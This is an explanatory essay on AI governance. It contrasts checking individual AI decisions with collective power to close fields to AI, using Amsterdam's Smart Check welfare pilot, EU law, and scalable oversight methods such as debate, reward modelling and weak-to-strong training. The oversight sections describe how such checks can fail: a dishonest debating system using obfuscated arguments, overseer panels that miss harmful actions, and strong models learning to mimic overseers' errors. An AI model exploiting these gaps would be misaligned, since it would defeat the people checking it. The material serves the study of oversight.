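# Oversight of individual AI decisions and collective authority over where AI operates

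## Two kinds of control over AI

Public agencies, hospitals and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whose benefits to investigate, which patients need extra care and what to attack. Controlling such systems can mean checking their individual decisions and correcting mistakes. It can also mean deciding whether AI should do that kind of work at all. Arguments over AI policy often conflate the two, and people who agree that humans should stay in control may want quite different things.

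Decision-level oversight means checking particular outputs or actions of an AI system, before or after they take effect. For example, a doctor might reread a scan that the software has marked clear, or a judge might set aside a risk score. Authority over domains is the power of a group or institution to decide whether anyone may use AI in a field at all, and on what terms. A domain here is a field of activity with its own purpose and rules, such as psychotherapy or criminal sentencing.

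Oversight of individual decisions usually falls to one official or professional, who acts after the system has produced an output. Authority over where AI operates belongs to a legislature, or sometimes to a court, a profession or a union, and these bodies can act before anyone has built a system. The biggest difference is that an overseer who rejects an output blocks only that output, and the system continues to handle other cases, whereas a legislature that rejects AI in a field leaves no outputs there to review.

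### A welfare agency that scores claims

Suppose a welfare agency scores every claim for fraud risk. An official can overturn one flag, a regulator can refuse one scoring system, and a legislature can decide that nobody may score claimants at all. In 2019, Amsterdam began designing a similar model, Smart Check, to identify the benefit applications most likely to contain serious errors. It used patterns from 3,400 past investigations to turn 15 characteristics of each applicant, including assets and earlier benefits, into a risk score, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

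When an application got a high score, people still decided what happened to it. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry on Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, a Dutch government database, lists the steps. One enforcement employee checked whether the application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and someone from another department made the final decision. Staff could also refer an application that the model had passed. This is oversight of individual decisions, shared among several people. But when the first employee dropped a flag, this helped only that applicant and did not change how the model scored later ones.

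System approval, or permission to use one tested AI system, lies between the official's power and the legislature's. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, explains that under the European Union's AI Act a national authority can order a system off the market if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights and breaks the Act's requirements. In Amsterdam, the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte each approved Smart Check, and in 2023 the city tried it on live applications. Over nearly 1,600 applications, the model flagged more people, although the city had wanted it to flag fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding the cases that deserved scrutiny. The Pulitzer Center reported that it also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Rutger Groot Wassink,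 the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot that November.

Stopping a system has a wider effect than overturning a flag because it spares every later applicant that particular model, but it doesn't rule out scoring applicants with another one. The project manager wanted about twelve more months to refine Smart Check, and Groot Wassink's stated reason for stopping it, its bias, would not have ruled out a better model.

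Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, had raised the larger question in March 2022. It wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end, and that the method was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. The committee could only advise. The elected city council heard of the pilot in the month it was due to start, and one member, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote. After the pilot failed, Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser, said that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. This in effect closes the domain to AI in one city, but an administrative choice is easier to undo than a law. It also returned the work to caseworkers, whose own flags the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

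EU lawmakers have banned some ways of scoring welfare claimants, but not all. Since 2 February 2025 the AI Act has prohibited eight practices, including "social scoring". Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator, gives the example of a welfare agency that estimates the probability of fraud from unrelated data such as skin colour. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* allow lawful evaluations of people for a specific, legitimate purpose. The definition of authority over domains therefore has to include the terms on which AI may be used, as well as whether it may be used at all.

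| | Decision-level oversight | System approval | Authority over domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | One output or action | One tested system | A field of activity |
| Who decides in the welfare example | The official handling the claim | A regulator | A legislature |
| When | Once the system has scored the claim | Before use, or later if problems appear | At any time, even before a system exists |
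| What "no" means | This flag falls | This model stays out, though another may replace it | Nobody uses AI to score claimants |

The two kinds of control overlap in practice, because lawmakers often allow AI in a domain on the condition that a person checks its decisions. Washington State, for instance, lets its agencies use facial recognition in certain cases, but only with "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) includes this example in its survey of 41 such policies.

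### The human in the loop

Most rules of this sort call for a "human in the loop", a person who must approve, or can change, an AI decision before it takes effect. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define this person as someone involved in "a single, particular algorithmic decision". They consider this a poor definition but use it because most regulators think in those terms. A "human on the loop", by contrast, oversees the process without taking part in each decision.

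The label "human in the loop" covers very different amounts of work. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end of the process, and close involvement throughout. In 2019, an expert group that advised the European Commission described another role, the human in command, who supervises a system as a whole and can decide when or whether to use it. This role is closer to system approval than to authority over domains, because the choice concerns one system and the organisation running that system would ordinarily make it.

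Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable a person to override or reverse an output, interrupt the system, and decide in any particular situation not to use it. A caseworker with these powers can refuse to rely on the score in front of her, but she cannot refuse on behalf of all claimants. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, these obligations start on 2 December 2027, more than a year later than lawmakers first planned, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

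People who can override an AI system may not use that power well. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when there are signs that it is wrong. Green describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when a caseworker passes an application with obvious gaps because the model did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence, as when a caseworker investigates a claimant whose papers are plainly in order. To counter this, Amsterdam wrote instructions against trusting its model too much and trained staff to use the results, though neither step shows that staff resisted the bias.

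### Objections that better AI would answer, and objections that it would not

People may oppose an AI system because it works badly. This performance-based objection fades if the AI becomes good enough, whereas a principle-based objection remains however well the AI performs.

In a 2025 working paper, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to measure how much resistance to AI depends on its performance and how much is moral. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* summarises the paper. Friis and Riley asked 2,357 US adults to rate occupations from a list of 940, first for AI as it was and then for an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. The share of occupations for which respondents supported automation rose from 30% to 58%. For a small group, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists,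 better performance made no difference. Friis and Riley place fraud examiners among the jobs where AI is capable but people reject it on moral grounds, which suggests that a more accurate Smart Check might still have met resistance. The answers concern a hypothetical AI, and they show people's objections without establishing whether those objections are sound.

In real disputes the two are hard to separate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, thought Smart Check "fundamentally a bad idea", and asked whether a city may legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge future behaviour that nobody can predict. His objection is partly one of principle, but the claim that nobody can predict the behaviour is about performance, and a sufficiently good model would refute it. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by the journalists who audited the model,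 traces the different lessons people drew from the case to a deeper disagreement over whether careful design can make such systems acceptable or whether some uses of AI are incompatible with human rights.

Surveys can word their questions to separate principled objections from objections to consequences. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measures principled opposition by asking whether people agree, for example, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms. It leaves out worries about civilian harm or escalation, because opposition on those grounds depends on what the weapons turn out to do.

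Objections to how well AI performs can justify closing a domain to it as well as checking its decisions. A legislature may, for example, close a domain temporarily because today's systems are poor. Objections of principle are tied more closely to closing a domain, since neither test results nor a right to have errors corrected would resolve the objection of someone who thinks the practice wrong in itself. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports research in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and left their basic rejection in place. That fits a principled objection, although people who merely expect appeals to fail would probably answer the same way.

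### Where the distinction comes from

In 2018 Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum warned that people working on biased algorithms were overlooking questions that come first: "Which systems really deserve to be built?", who is best placed to build them, "And who decides?" They wanted forms of accountability outside the companies and accessible to the public. The law professor Frank Pasquale quoted them in 2019 in the LPE Project's *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*, where he divided the field into two waves. People in the first wave work to improve existing systems, while those in the second ask whether anyone should use the systems at all and, if so, who gets to govern them.

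Pasquale's main example was facial recognition. First-wave researchers had shown that many systems failed to identify minorities' faces, and they worked to make the systems identify those faces as reliably as the majority's. Second-wave critics asked why a surveillance tool should work equally well on everybody, and proposed banning it or licensing it only for socially productive uses. Pasquale thought the waves were largely complementary, because the critics slowed deployment and so gave the reformers time. He also expected them to clash over measures such as adding more minority faces to a database, which reformers would see as a repair and critics as a further intrusion.

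In another essay, *Odd Numbers*, published in Real Life, Pasquale traced the dispute to the question of whom algorithms should be accountable to. He argued that accountability to engineers will usually mean collecting more data to make the algorithms less biased, while accountability to the public at large can mean limiting their use or not developing them.

Pasquale's first wave is not quite decision-level oversight, because auditing a model for bias concerns the whole system and is closer to system approval. In a footnote, Green restricts "human oversight" to human judgment at the moment when an algorithm makes a specific prediction, such as when a judge decides whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant. He contrasts it with democratic and institutional ways of governing algorithms, such as people's councils and public task forces. His own remedy is public approval before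 an agency adopts an algorithm. Other work deliberately addresses only one of the two kinds of control. Crootof and colleagues set aside the question of whether people should delegate certain weighty decisions to machines at all, partly because, as they admit, they "generally can't agree with each other".

### Four views, and where they part

Four views compete over which kind of control matters:

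- Supporters of checking AI decision by decision hold that harm comes from particular wrong outputs, and that control belongs where someone can catch them.
- Supporters of closing some domains by collective decision hold that certain work should stay with people however good AI becomes, and that the public or the affected group should say which work that is.
- Those who would open domains one at a time put the burden of proof on whoever wants to bring AI in, and let evidence from each field settle the matter.
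- Opponents of public limits hold that governments should not fence AI out of whole fields, and would leave the choice to the people and firms who use it.

Part of the disagreement is about facts. If people mostly approve whatever the machine proposes, oversight of individual decisions protects less than its supporters hope. Much then depends on scalable oversight, which is research on supervising AI whose work people cannot fully check unaided, usually with help from other AI. Its immediate aim is better checking, and it is less clear whether it can do anything for authority over where AI operates. That depends on a disagreement of principle about whether reliable checking, if achieved, would settle where AI belongs. Someone who objects only to how well AI performs could accept that it would, but a member of Amsterdam's Participation Council who thought the scoring of claimants an affront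 to their rights could not.

The views also differ over who may legitimately close a domain to AI and whether doing so works. General-purpose models make closing a domain harder because people can use them in many domains. A city can switch off a fraud model that it built for one task, but a legislature that closes psychotherapy to AI still has to deal with people who confide in a chatbot whose maker never sold it as a therapist.

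## The case for checking AI decision by decision

Smart Check affected a benefit applicant in Amsterdam through one decision, whether the city would investigate her application. People who favour decision-level oversight argue that AI does its harm through particular decisions, such as a refused benefit or a tumour missed on a scan, so reliably catching the wrong ones protects the people they would have hurt and still lets the right ones through. A city that bans scoring altogether loses whatever the software does better than its staff.

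Governments may lose a good deal by not using AI. Green, though a critic of human oversight, cites evidence that algorithms make some of the predictions governments need more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants do. He traces the appeal of oversight to an old dilemma for caseworkers, judges and police officers, who must treat everyone alike yet respond to each person's circumstances. Software applies the same rules to every case, whereas a caseworker can adapt when the rules don't fit. Lawmakers who combine the two hope for consistency in ordinary cases and judgement in unusual ones.

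People can also support checking individual decisions without agreeing much about where AI belongs. A councillor who likes automated fraud checks and one who would never have bought the software can both accept that a claimant should not face investigation because the model misread her rent. This matters more with general-purpose models, because a reviewer can examine their answers in any field.

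The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, favours checking AI decisions as they are made. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes real-time oversight as the most consequential of several stages of oversight, because the operator can still stop an output before it takes effect. An appeal comes too late to do that, and it depends on the claimant, who may not know that she can appeal and may wait a long time for an answer.

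Some supporters would want a person to look at each case even if that person never found a mistake. Green cites Reuben Binns's argument that individual justice requires human judgement wherever a decision depends on ethics and context. This argument objects in principle to leaving decisions to software, but it supports involving a person in every case rather than closing a domain to AI.

### Oversight duties in law

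Many lawmakers have followed the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the processing is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. Even then, the organisation must safeguard the person's rights, for example by letting them ask for human intervention.

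Of the 41 policies that Green surveyed, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, and all 20 are passed or proposed legislation. Kenya and South Africa, for instance, prohibit such decisions by default, while Brazil and Uganda allow them but require protections for the people concerned. Twelve of the 20 expressly let someone request human review after a decision.

An agency can escape a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click through the software's recommendations, and in courts and child welfare offices a person usually makes the final decision anyway. Seven of the policies in Green's survey therefore call for "meaningful" human input. None defines the word precisely, but together they describe a reviewer who understands how the algorithm works, weighs all the other relevant information, and has the competence and authority to disagree. Britain has since added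 a similar standard to its own version of the GDPR. Under the new article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so having an employee click through recommendations no longer avoids the restriction.

The other 14 policies stress human discretion. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in the 2021 wording that Green quotes, requires federal agencies to build points for human intervention into decisions with a high or very high impact, and to leave the final decision to a person. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of child neglect, the human services department answered critics by pointing out that supervisors have "full discretion" over which calls to pursue. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court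 accepted the use of a commercial risk score in criminal sentencing on the understanding that judges would use their discretion with each defendant. In all three places, the software is accepted because a person can overrule it. Ten of the 14 documents concern this child welfare tool or criminal risk scores in the United States. Green chose these cases because they were controversial, so his counts are a poor guide to how common each approach is worldwide.

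Article 22 may change, but the existing text stands until negotiations finish. The European Commission proposed rewriting it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus. An early draft from the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop the rewrite, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council had agreed its position and that talks could begin once the European Parliament had settled its own.

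Article 14 of the AI Act is broader, because it applies to high-risk systems that only advise as well as to those that decide. The European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

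Article 14 of the EU AI Act directs overseers to focus on the risks that arise when people use a system for its intended purpose or misuse it in foreseeable ways. The Act deals separately with whether that purpose is a good one, partly through its list of prohibited practices.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Lawmakers gave late technical standards as one reason. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published one standard, on quality management. Providers therefore still have no agreed technical description of effective oversight.

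### Ten thousand decisions a day

Suppose an agency's AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day and a reviewer spends three minutes on each, which is not long for a benefit file. The reviews would take 500 hours a day, so the agency would need about 63 people working eight hours without a break. If two people had to check every decision separately, as with biometric matches, it would need 125.

It could check a sample instead. Reviewing one decision in twenty takes 25 hours a day, which is about three people's work. But if 1% of the decisions are wrong, there are 100 errors a day, and a random sample will contain about five of them. Even if the reviewers catch all five, the other 95 go through. Sampling is therefore a good way to estimate how often a system makes mistakes, but it leaves most of the people affected by them unprotected.

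Reviewers would do better if they knew which decisions most needed checking. The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should recognise cases it cannot handle, such as those where income records conflict with what the applicant declared, and pass them to a person. It also cautions that automated systems are often bad at judging their own limits. If the system can't identify its own doubtful decisions, something else has to, probably another AI given the number of decisions.

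AI companies already face the problem in their own work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if its staff cannot read code as fast as its models produce it. An OpenAI researcher wrote that people were still reading the code a model generation or so earlier, but staff now have to ask one copy of a model to read what another has produced. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output could overwhelm human reviewers long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand.

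Their own remedy keeps people as the overseers. Independent auditors would pick out a piece of research or code and question the staff responsible, who would have to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. This is also sampling, but it tests whether anyone understands the work, and it gives staff a reason to read what they approve.

### Two statements of the problem

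Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to get more out of each hour of human attention. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, described the problem, which Bodkin and colleagues summarise as using limited human oversight effectively when training AI. One of the 2016 paper's examples is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put stray phones aside. Asking the staff whether they have lost anything would show whether the robot gets this right. The staff are able to judge but don't have time to be asked about every item, so the robot must learn the difference from occasional checks.

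In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Samuel Bowman and colleagues posed the harder problem of overseeing AI that might "outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". More time may not help, since a reviewer with a week might still be unable to tell whether a long proof is sound. To study this problem before such systems existed, they proposed tasks at which a model beats laypeople but not specialists. Laypeople try to get reliable answers from the model, and specialists then grade those answers.

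The 10,000 benefit decisions are mostly the kind of problem that Amodei and colleagues described, because a caseworker could judge each file if she had the time. Checking an AI's research is increasingly the other kind, where a person may be unable to judge the work even with enough time. Bodkin and colleagues say the field has made progress in limited scenarios, but they know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

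### Debate

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate each other. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so in training each learns to expose the other's mistakes.

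Two AI systems might debate whether a claimant hid income. One points to a €900 payment into her account. The other replies that the payment was a returned rental deposit and cites the line of the bank statement that shows this. The judge then only has to read that line, instead of searching the whole file for it.

Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who hears from one system can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check once someone supplies them. If two systems debate and both play perfectly, the same judge can settle anything in PSPACE, a class theorists believe is much larger. In practice, systems do not play perfectly, and judges can be charmed or confused.

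A dishonest system may also build an argument so long and tangled that its opponent knows it contains an error but can't find it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) cites 2025 work by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues on the conditions under which debate stays reliable despite such arguments.

### Recursive reward modelling

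Reward modelling saves human effort in training AI systems. A user rates or compares samples of a system's behaviour, and a separate reward model learns to predict those judgements. The system then trains to score well with the reward model, which can rate far more attempts than any user could read.

This fails when the user cannot judge even the samples. Jan Leike and colleagues, in *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (2018), proposed training simpler AI assistants to help her. In their example, the user is training a system to write fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take far too long, so one assistant summarises the plot, another checks the grammar, and others follow the characters or assess the prose. The user uses their reports to rate the book, and her rating trains the novel-writing system's reward model. She trains the assistants in the same way,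 by rating their help. The method is recursive because she can train still simpler assistants to help her judge any assistant's work that she cannot judge unaided.

For this to work, judging the result has to be easier than producing it, and each assistant's job has to be easier than the job it helps to assess. The assistants must also be fairly accurate, because their errors carry over into the assessments that rely on them. If the plot summary leaves out a contradiction, the user rates the book too highly, and the novelist learns that such contradictions don't lower the rating.

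### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Debate and recursive reward modelling both try to make the overseer better informed. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked how much a strong model could learn from an overseer who stays weak. Nobody could yet test this on superhuman AI, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human overseer and a larger one in place of the superhuman system.

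The researchers first train the small model on correct answers, so that it performs the task moderately well. It then labels new examples, with some mistakes, and the large model trains on those labels. For comparison, the researchers train another copy of the large model on correct answers. They measure success by the share of the performance gap that the large model recovers:

performance gap recovered = (large model trained on weak labels − small model) ÷ (large model trained on correct answers − small model)

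If the small model is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on its labels is right 75% of the time, and the comparison copy is right 90% of the time, the large model has recovered half the gap between the other two. A score of zero would mean the large model was no more accurate than the small one.

The large model can do better than its teacher, even though the training objective mainly rewards agreement with the weak labels, because it already has much of the relevant ability from earlier training and the labels only need to show it which task to perform. In one version, Burns and colleagues also rewarded the large model for confident answers that contradicted the labels. The method fails if the large model learns to reproduce its overseer's mistakes. This is a real danger with human overseers, since a very capable model might become good at predicting what people would say. Unlike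 in ordinary checking, the overseer supplies labels during training and need not inspect anything once the model is in use.

### Calibrated Collective Oversight

A method from 2026 comes closer to the oversight Article 14 describes, because it intervenes before each action takes effect. Overman and Bayati designed it for AI agents, which take many actions in sequence.

At each step the agent proposes several actions and gives each a score, *U*, for how useful it expects the action to be. One option is always a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. A panel of overseers, which may be smaller AI models or simple safety checks, then scores the same actions. The method adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for the baseline. This total, Δ, is the action's penalty. The agent must take the action with the highest *U* − λΔ, where λ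 sets how cautious the system is.

An agent that handles benefit payments might rate stopping a payment at 10, asking the claimant for documents at 7 and referring the case to a caseworker, the baseline, at 2. The overseers' penalty might be 7 for stopping the payment and 2 for requesting documents. Each action's score is its rating minus λ times its penalty. With λ at 0.5, stopping the payment still scores highest, at 6.5 against 6 for requesting documents. With λ at 1, the agent asks for documents, which now scores 5 against 3 for stopping the payment. With λ at 3, both actions score below 2 and the case goes to the caseworker. The overseers did not have to agree on the right answer or know as much as the agent.

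The system adjusts λ as it goes along. After each action it receives a loss, ℓ, between 0 for no harm and 1 for the worst, and updates its caution by the rule

λ(next) = λ(now) + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the operator will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 5% and η is 0.1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless actions cancel out one harmful one. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss settles at or below the target in the long run, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets. In their tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the rates of harm came close to the targets.

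The guarantee holds only if the baseline is safe. If referring cases to a caseworker also hurts claimants, for instance through delay, no amount of caution will reduce the harm. Harm must also be reported after each action, which is easy when a program crashes but hard when a family loses a payment it was entitled to and never complains. And if every overseer gives a harmful action the same score as the baseline, the action receives no penalty. The guarantee also applies only to an average, so it does not protect any particular claimant. An agency that set α at 5% for 10,000 decisions a day would be accepting up to 500 harmful ones.

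### What the methods take as given

Each of these proposals begins with a task for the AI, someone or something to oversee it, and a standard for telling good work from bad.

| | Task | Overseer | Standard of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning robot | Tidying an office | The people who work there | What they would say if someone asked them |
| Laypeople and specialists | Questions that specialists can answer | Laypeople working with the model | The specialists' verdict |
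| Debate | Answering a question | A human judge | True and useful information, as the judge sees it |
| Recursive reward modelling | Whatever the user wants done | The user and her AI assistants | The user's intentions |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Tasks with known answers | A smaller model | The researchers' correct answers |
| Calibrated Collective Oversight | The agent's job | A panel of scoring models or checks | The loss, and the rate of harm that the operator will tolerate |

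Supporters of checking can reasonably call it a strength that researchers can work on finding errors in benefit decisions without first settling whether cities should score claimants. The same technique may later be useful in a hospital or a software company. But none of the methods includes a step where the overseer decides whether AI should do the work. Calibrated Collective Oversight comes closest, because its baseline can hand a case to a person, but the next case still goes to the agent.

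## The case for closing some domains by collective decision

Scalable oversight doesn't settle whether AI should do the work at all. People who want to close some domains think that AI should not do certain kinds of work, and that the public or those affected should be able to enforce that limit. These claims are separate, since a therapist may refuse to use chatbots in her own practice and still think the law should let other therapists use them.

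### Work that computers ought not to do

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known early argument for closing some domains to computers in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Ten years earlier he had published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning what people typed into questions. People confided in it even though it understood nothing. Weizenbaum was appalled when the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues suggested that a computer might one day treat several hundred patients an hour.

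He argued that psychotherapy, judging and some other work depend on one person respecting and understanding another. He thought a computer could not do this, however intelligent it became, because it has not lived a human life. He concluded that people ought not to give computers such work, whether or not anyone could program them to do it.

Weizenbaum also argued, more cautiously, that people should not yet give computers tasks that need wisdom, because nobody knew how to make computers wise. This objection is about performance, so it would no longer apply if computers became wise enough. Only his argument about respect and understanding would justify keeping AI out of a domain permanently.

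John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", replied in a review the same year that computer psychotherapy would be moral if it cured people. He and Weizenbaum disagreed about what therapy is for. Recovery rates are enough to judge a chatbot therapist if the aim is to relieve depression, but not if a therapist also owes the patient another person's understanding. McCarthy's view seems closer to what most patients want, since someone with severe depression would probably accept relief from something that doesn't understand them. Weizenbaum's view is more convincing for work such as comforting the dying, where there is no separate result to measure.

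Weizenbaum was mainly addressing other scientists, whom he urged to refuse such projects. The case for letting the public decide came from elsewhere.

### Technologies that settle political questions

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that technologies can be political in two senses. Some settle a dispute within a community through their design or arrangement. Others need, or strongly favour, a particular distribution of power, as the atom bomb needs a strict chain of command.

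One of Winner's examples of the first sense was a mechanical tomato harvester developed by University of California researchers. Only large farms could afford it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner did not think anyone had plotted this. The machine's adoption determined who would farm and who would work, and nobody had consulted the people affected.

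Winner compared such innovations to legislation. He argued, roughly, that a technology that redistributes power or livelihoods acts like a law, so people in a democracy should have a say in whether to adopt it, as they do in the laws they live under. He distinguished this yes-or-no choice from later choices about design, and warned that both become hard to reverse once people have invested money and formed habits. The argument does not depend on the machine's accuracy, because a harvester that never bruised a tomato would have put the same farms out of business.

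The argument justifies letting the public decide, but it gives no reason to decide against a technology. If Californians had voted on the harvester, they might have approved it. The argument also applies too widely, since most successful technologies put some people out of work. Anyone who uses it to close a domain must also explain why the change there is large or bad enough to refuse.

### According to the law or not at all

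Public authorities could also treat a domain as closed until a legislature opens it. *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Used According to the Law* (Nemitz, 2022) describes such a rule in Germany, where public bodies usually need a specific legal basis before they automate a decision. At the time, laws allowing automation existed only where the rules were highly numerical, as in calculating taxes or benefits. German law excluded automated decisions wherever an official had to use discretion.

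Officials may use public power only as the law allows, and, in Nemitz's words, "Only a human can exercise discretion." Together, these premises imply that the state may not hand discretionary decisions to AI at all, and may automate other decisions only with the legislature's prior approval. An agency that wants to score benefit claimants would therefore need a legislative vote first. In Amsterdam, by contrast, the city council learned of the pilot as it was about to start.

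Nemitz also worries that automation could stop voters from changing policy. A newly elected majority may find that the previous one bought systems that are too expensive to adapt. He points out that judges dissent, teachers protest and doctors try new methods, and that no technology had "so far" shown such capacities. This was a claim about the systems of 2022, and better AI could make it false. Software can also be easier to redirect than staff, because an agency can change one program overnight but may need months to retrain its caseworkers.

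The rule about discretion looks more durable, but Nemitz gives little argument for it. He may mean that only people can weigh unusual circumstances well, which is an objection about AI's performance, or that the law should give discretion only to people, which needs a further reason.

### Decisions that need an answerable person

Answerability could supply that reason. The argument goes like this:

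1. A decision to imprison someone, or to use force against them, has authority only if a person who can answer for it has made it.
2. To answer for a decision, one must be able to give one's own reasons for it and to suffer blame or loss of office if they are bad.
3. An AI system can produce reasons, but it cannot suffer blame or lose an office.
4. Therefore AI should not make such decisions, even if it would be right more often than a judge.

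The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson made a democratic version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argued that people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves. A judge who sentences a thief could one day be tried under the same criminal law, which is not true of a machine.

Pope Leo XIV has made similar points. In August 2026 he warned the International Institute of Administrative Sciences against entrusting decisions about life to machines, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope applauds institute’s attention to AI*. On 30 October he said that decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force must stay under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight", according to Silverman (2026), *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*. He also told scientists that making AI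 systems legal persons would risk obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. This bears on the third premise, which legal personhood might seem to get around because a legal person can be liable.

Leo spoke of both kinds of control. Human oversight of decisions about freedom works case by case, and a court could provide it while using AI every day. But he also said that people have a responsibility to "reject" some applications when necessary, and he urged governments to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

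The argument from answerability has the same ambiguity. A judge who reads an AI's recommendation, weighs it and can defend the sentence in her own words has made the decision herself, whereas one who adopts every recommendation has only approved the AI's decision. If most judges would come to adopt recommendations routinely, a legislature has grounds to ban the advice too, but those grounds depend on a prediction about how judges will behave. Answerability alone rules out AI as the judge but not as an adviser.

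Nemitz insists that a person or organisation is always responsible for using an algorithm. He welcomes the European Court of Justice's rejection of Google's argument that it was not responsible for its search results because a machine had produced them. Holding a company or a minister responsible for a system as a whole may be enough for search results, but it is harder to accept for a prison sentence, because the minister who answers for a sentencing system has never considered the defendant's case.

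### Weak and strong democratic control

Closing a domain also requires an institution with the power to do it, and *Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) proposes several. The paper starts from what the sociologist Ulrich Beck called "subpolitics", meaning politics inside one part of society, such as a profession or a body that sets technical standards. For example, data scientists make a political choice when they choose a fairness measure for a fraud model, but they settle it by their own methods and standards of evidence, and people without the right qualifications can't take part. Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that most existing proposals for governing AI don't address whether it should be used at all in a field such as child protection.

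His "weak" democratic control covers only the state's own use of AI. It has three requirements:

- The public must know which systems the government uses, and for what purpose.
- Legislation must authorise each use or range of uses, so that an agency can't buy predictive software as casually as it buys a word processor.
- An authority independent of the executive must supervise.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that requiring a human in the loop for every decision would not prevent some harms, because they don't come from any single decision. In one American state, officials withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud, but social work remained automated and its staff remained less skilled, which no reviewer of individual fraud flags could have prevented.

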